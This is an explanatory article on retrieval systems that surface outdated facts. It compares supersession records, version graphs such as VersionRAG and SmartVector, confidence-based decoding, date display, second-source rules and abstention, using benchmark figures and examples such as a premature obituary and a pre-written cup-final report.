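In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) tested several repairs on 468 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rode for. The facts and their dates came from Wikidata, a public database. The table shows how often each method ranked the current statement first.

| Method | Dates and order correct | Dates scrambled | Order of arrival scrambled |
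|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 46.4% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Newer of the two closest matches | 92.5% | 48.4% | 92.5% |
| Latest arrival overwrites the old value | 97.2% | 97.2% | 47.2% |
| Arrival overwrites only if its date is later | 97.2% | 48.8% | 97.2% |

Each repair depended on one signal and did little better than similarity alone when that signal was wrong. Neither signal is fully reliable in web search. A crawler might fetch Harwick's old page a week after the report of Estmere's win, and a system that went by order of arrival would list Harwick as the holders again. When Murshed made an older statement arrive last for a quarter of the facts, the simple overwriting method's score fell from 97.2% to 72.9%. Overwriting also deletes the current statement in such cases, which removes a contradiction that might have made the model less confident in the old one.

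The system must also detect when two statements are about the same fact. Murshed's overwriting method searched for a person's or organisation's full name. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, its score fell to 16.9%. Approximate name matching raised it to 71.4%, still well below the score with full names.

Recording when a statement stopped being true helps little if the search ignores the record. In a smaller test with 150 facts, Murshed found that Graphiti, a memory system for AI agents, had marked 157 of 179 replaced statements as no longer valid. But its default search ignored those marks and ranked the current statement first only 34.7% of the time. When the search used the marks, this rose to 83.3%.

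Mem0, a similar product, is meant to overwrite old values. *MoM* (2026) found that Mem0's rate of stale answers rose from 43.8% to 59.2% as the history grew about fortyfold. It had recorded only 8.6% of the changes, though its makers designed it for conversations, not the long lists of invented facts in this test.

Showing the model retired statements can lead it to answer with old values. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a system that displayed these statements as closed entries with their dates answered 72 of 81 questions correctly, while one that described the history in ordinary prose answered 79 correctly.

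### Version graphs and curated collections

*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) builds a version graph, which records how whole documents replace one another, for software manuals and release notes. The graph links each document to its versions in order, and each version to its passages. The system also compares neighbouring versions and stores the differences, including unannounced changes. If a user asks about version 15.14.0 of a program, the system searches only that version. If the user asks when a function disappeared, it searches the stored changes.

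VersionRAG answered 90% of 100 questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. On ten questions about unannounced changes, it answered six correctly, and neither of the two systems it was compared with answered more than one.

Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applies a similar idea to individual passages. Xu's system, SmartVector, gives each passage a period of validity, a trust score, and links to passages that it replaces, contradicts or depends on. The search score combines these with similarity:

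score = 0.35 × similarity + 0.25 × time + 0.25 × trust + 0.15 × links

The time term drops to 0.05 when the date in question falls outside the passage's period of validity. Otherwise it halves with every 30 days of age.

In a test on invented company policies, search by similarity alone retrieved an outdated version for 35% of questions about the current rule, compared with 13.3% for SmartVector and 6.7% for a simpler score that used only similarity and time. The policies had correct dates, so the test can't show whether SmartVector's extra information would help when dates are wrong.

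Both systems suit collections that one organisation controls. A company can give each policy an identifier, number its versions and keep the old ones. On the open web, the club's page saying Harwick won and the newspaper's report that Estmere won are separate documents rather than versions of one, and nobody marks the club's page as replaced when the newspaper publishes. A system would have to infer the connection from the text, and extraction and name matching tend to fail at that step.

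Who can replace a statement also matters. In a company's collection, only the department that owns a policy can normally issue a new version. If a web system let any page retire any other, a hoax or a draft published by mistake could retire an accurate page. Huwiler and colleagues accept that a continuous stream such as news would need a different approach.

Wikidata, a public database, lists start and end years for many facts, including who held an office. Murshed used these years as the answer key. An assistant could check a politician's current job in Wikidata before relying on a news page, though the answer would depend on volunteers updating the entry promptly and correctly.

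### Changing how the model answers

Other repairs leave the retrieved pages alone and change what the model does with them, as the filtering step in TREK did.

**Confidence-based decoding** changes how the model chooses each word. In the version by Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the model reads each document separately as well as all of them together. Each document i gets a score at each step t of the answer:

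s(i, t) = q(i) + c(i, t)

The first part, q(i), is how strongly the model leans towards "yes" when asked whether the document contains enough information to answer the question. The second, c(i, t), is how clearly the document points to one next word. The method then adjusts the raw scores z from which the model picks that word:

z = z(all documents) + ε × [z(highest-scoring document) − z(lowest-scoring document)]

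Here ε is the difference between the two documents' values of s. The adjustment pushes the answer towards the document that seems most useful and away from the one that seems least useful.

Li and colleagues tested this on 568 questions about invented company facts. Each question came with one correct document among outdated, false and irrelevant ones. The method raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 17.8% to 21.5% with five documents, and from 10.6% to 13.0% with ten. The model still got most answers wrong, probably because neither part of the score compares dates. An outdated report can answer a question as completely as the current one and indicate the next word just as clearly.

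**Showing the model each statement's date** had a much larger effect in Murshed's test. The table shows how often two models answered correctly when given the five statements most similar to the question.

| Model | No dates | Year shown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.1% | 95.7% |

When the statements had no dates, moving the newer of the two closest matches to the front lowered Qwen's accuracy to 32.9%. Reversing the order of the statements turned that loss into a gain, so Qwen seems to have favoured whichever statement came last. With the years shown, its accuracy was 95.7%. Showing the dates may therefore matter more than ranking by them for a model that reads several statements. But every year in this test was correct, and TREK found that false dates mislead models.

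The answer can include the date, as in "Harwick held the cup as of June 2025". The statement then stays true after Estmere's win, and the user can see that it may need checking. SmartVector's prompt instructs the model to cite the source, version and date, but Xu measured only which passage ranked first. None of these experiments tested whether users notice such a date or act on it.

**Requiring a second source** is a narrower rule for claims that would be especially harmful if false, such as a death, or that many outlets would report at once, such as the result of a major final. The system needs to identify these claims and check whether the two reports are independent. An RFI obituary and Yahoo's copy of it, for example, are not. Comparing text and agency credits can reveal many copies, but not a report that another newsroom has rewritten.

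After the false report about Sam Altman, Onyx Digital proposed a second-source rule for death dates. The rule would delay some true answers and withhold others. For example, a local newspaper may be the only outlet to report the death of a retired teacher. An assistant could still be useful by attributing the claim: "The Harwick newspaper reported her death on Tuesday. I found no other report." None of the experiments described above tested a second-source rule, so they can't show how many errors it would prevent or how many true reports it would hold back.

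Yadav measured the drawback of **abstaining**, or declining to answer, by running ordinary retrieval on the same 90 questions with and without permission to decline.

| | Correct answers | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model had to answer | 62 | 29 |
| Model could decline | 30 | 11 |

These counts are calculated from Yadav's percentages. The first row adds up to 91 because the automatic grader sometimes counted one answer as both correct and outdated. Letting the system decline to answer prevented 18 outdated answers but also lost 32 correct ones. That may be worthwhile for a question about whether someone has died, but it isn't for a question about a software setting, which the user can check in seconds.

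### A pre-written page with a fresh date

The draft that the newspaper published by mistake on the Friday before the cup final is a different problem, because it was never true and its publication date is correct. The table shows how each repair would treat the draft on that Friday.

| Repair | What it needs to know | Effect on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Recency score | The age of the statement | Moves it up, because it is new |
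| Supersession record | Which statements concern the same fact, and which is later | Accepts it as the latest value |
| Version graph | Which documents are versions of one another | None, because it has no earlier version |
| Confidence-based decoding | How fully and clearly each document answers | Favours it, because it names a winner |
| Dates shown to the model | The page's date | None, unless the model also knows the date of the final |
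| Second source | Whether another outlet reported the result independently | Holds the result back |
| Abstaining | A reason for doubt | None, unless another check supplies the reason |

In the recency formula, a draft from today with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.93, while an accurate preview from yesterday with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.86. The draft would probably match the question better because it names a winner, which the preview can't do.

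A system that records when a statement stopped being true could make an error last longer. Suppose such a system had stored the fact that Queen Elizabeth II was alive, and then read RFI's premature obituary of her in November 2020. It would have marked the stored fact as no longer true and recorded her death. RFI later deleted the page, but that would not have reversed the change. The system would have needed a correction, or a rule that restored the old entry when the source for the new one disappeared.

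SmartVector's test came closest to measuring this problem. Xu added recent chat messages that gave wrong values for policies, then asked about twenty questions on those policies. SmartVector answered 61.9% correctly, the same as ranking by similarity alone. It gave chat messages a starting trust of 0.30, compared with 0.95 for an official database, but trust halves every 30 days unless people use or approve the passage. After 60 days without either, an official entry's trust falls to 0.24, below that of a new chat message. A leaked draft on a newspaper's website would probably start with more trust than a chat message.

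Checking against the fixture list would catch the cup final draft but not an obituary. Of the repairs in the table, only the second-source rule would reliably hold back an obituary.
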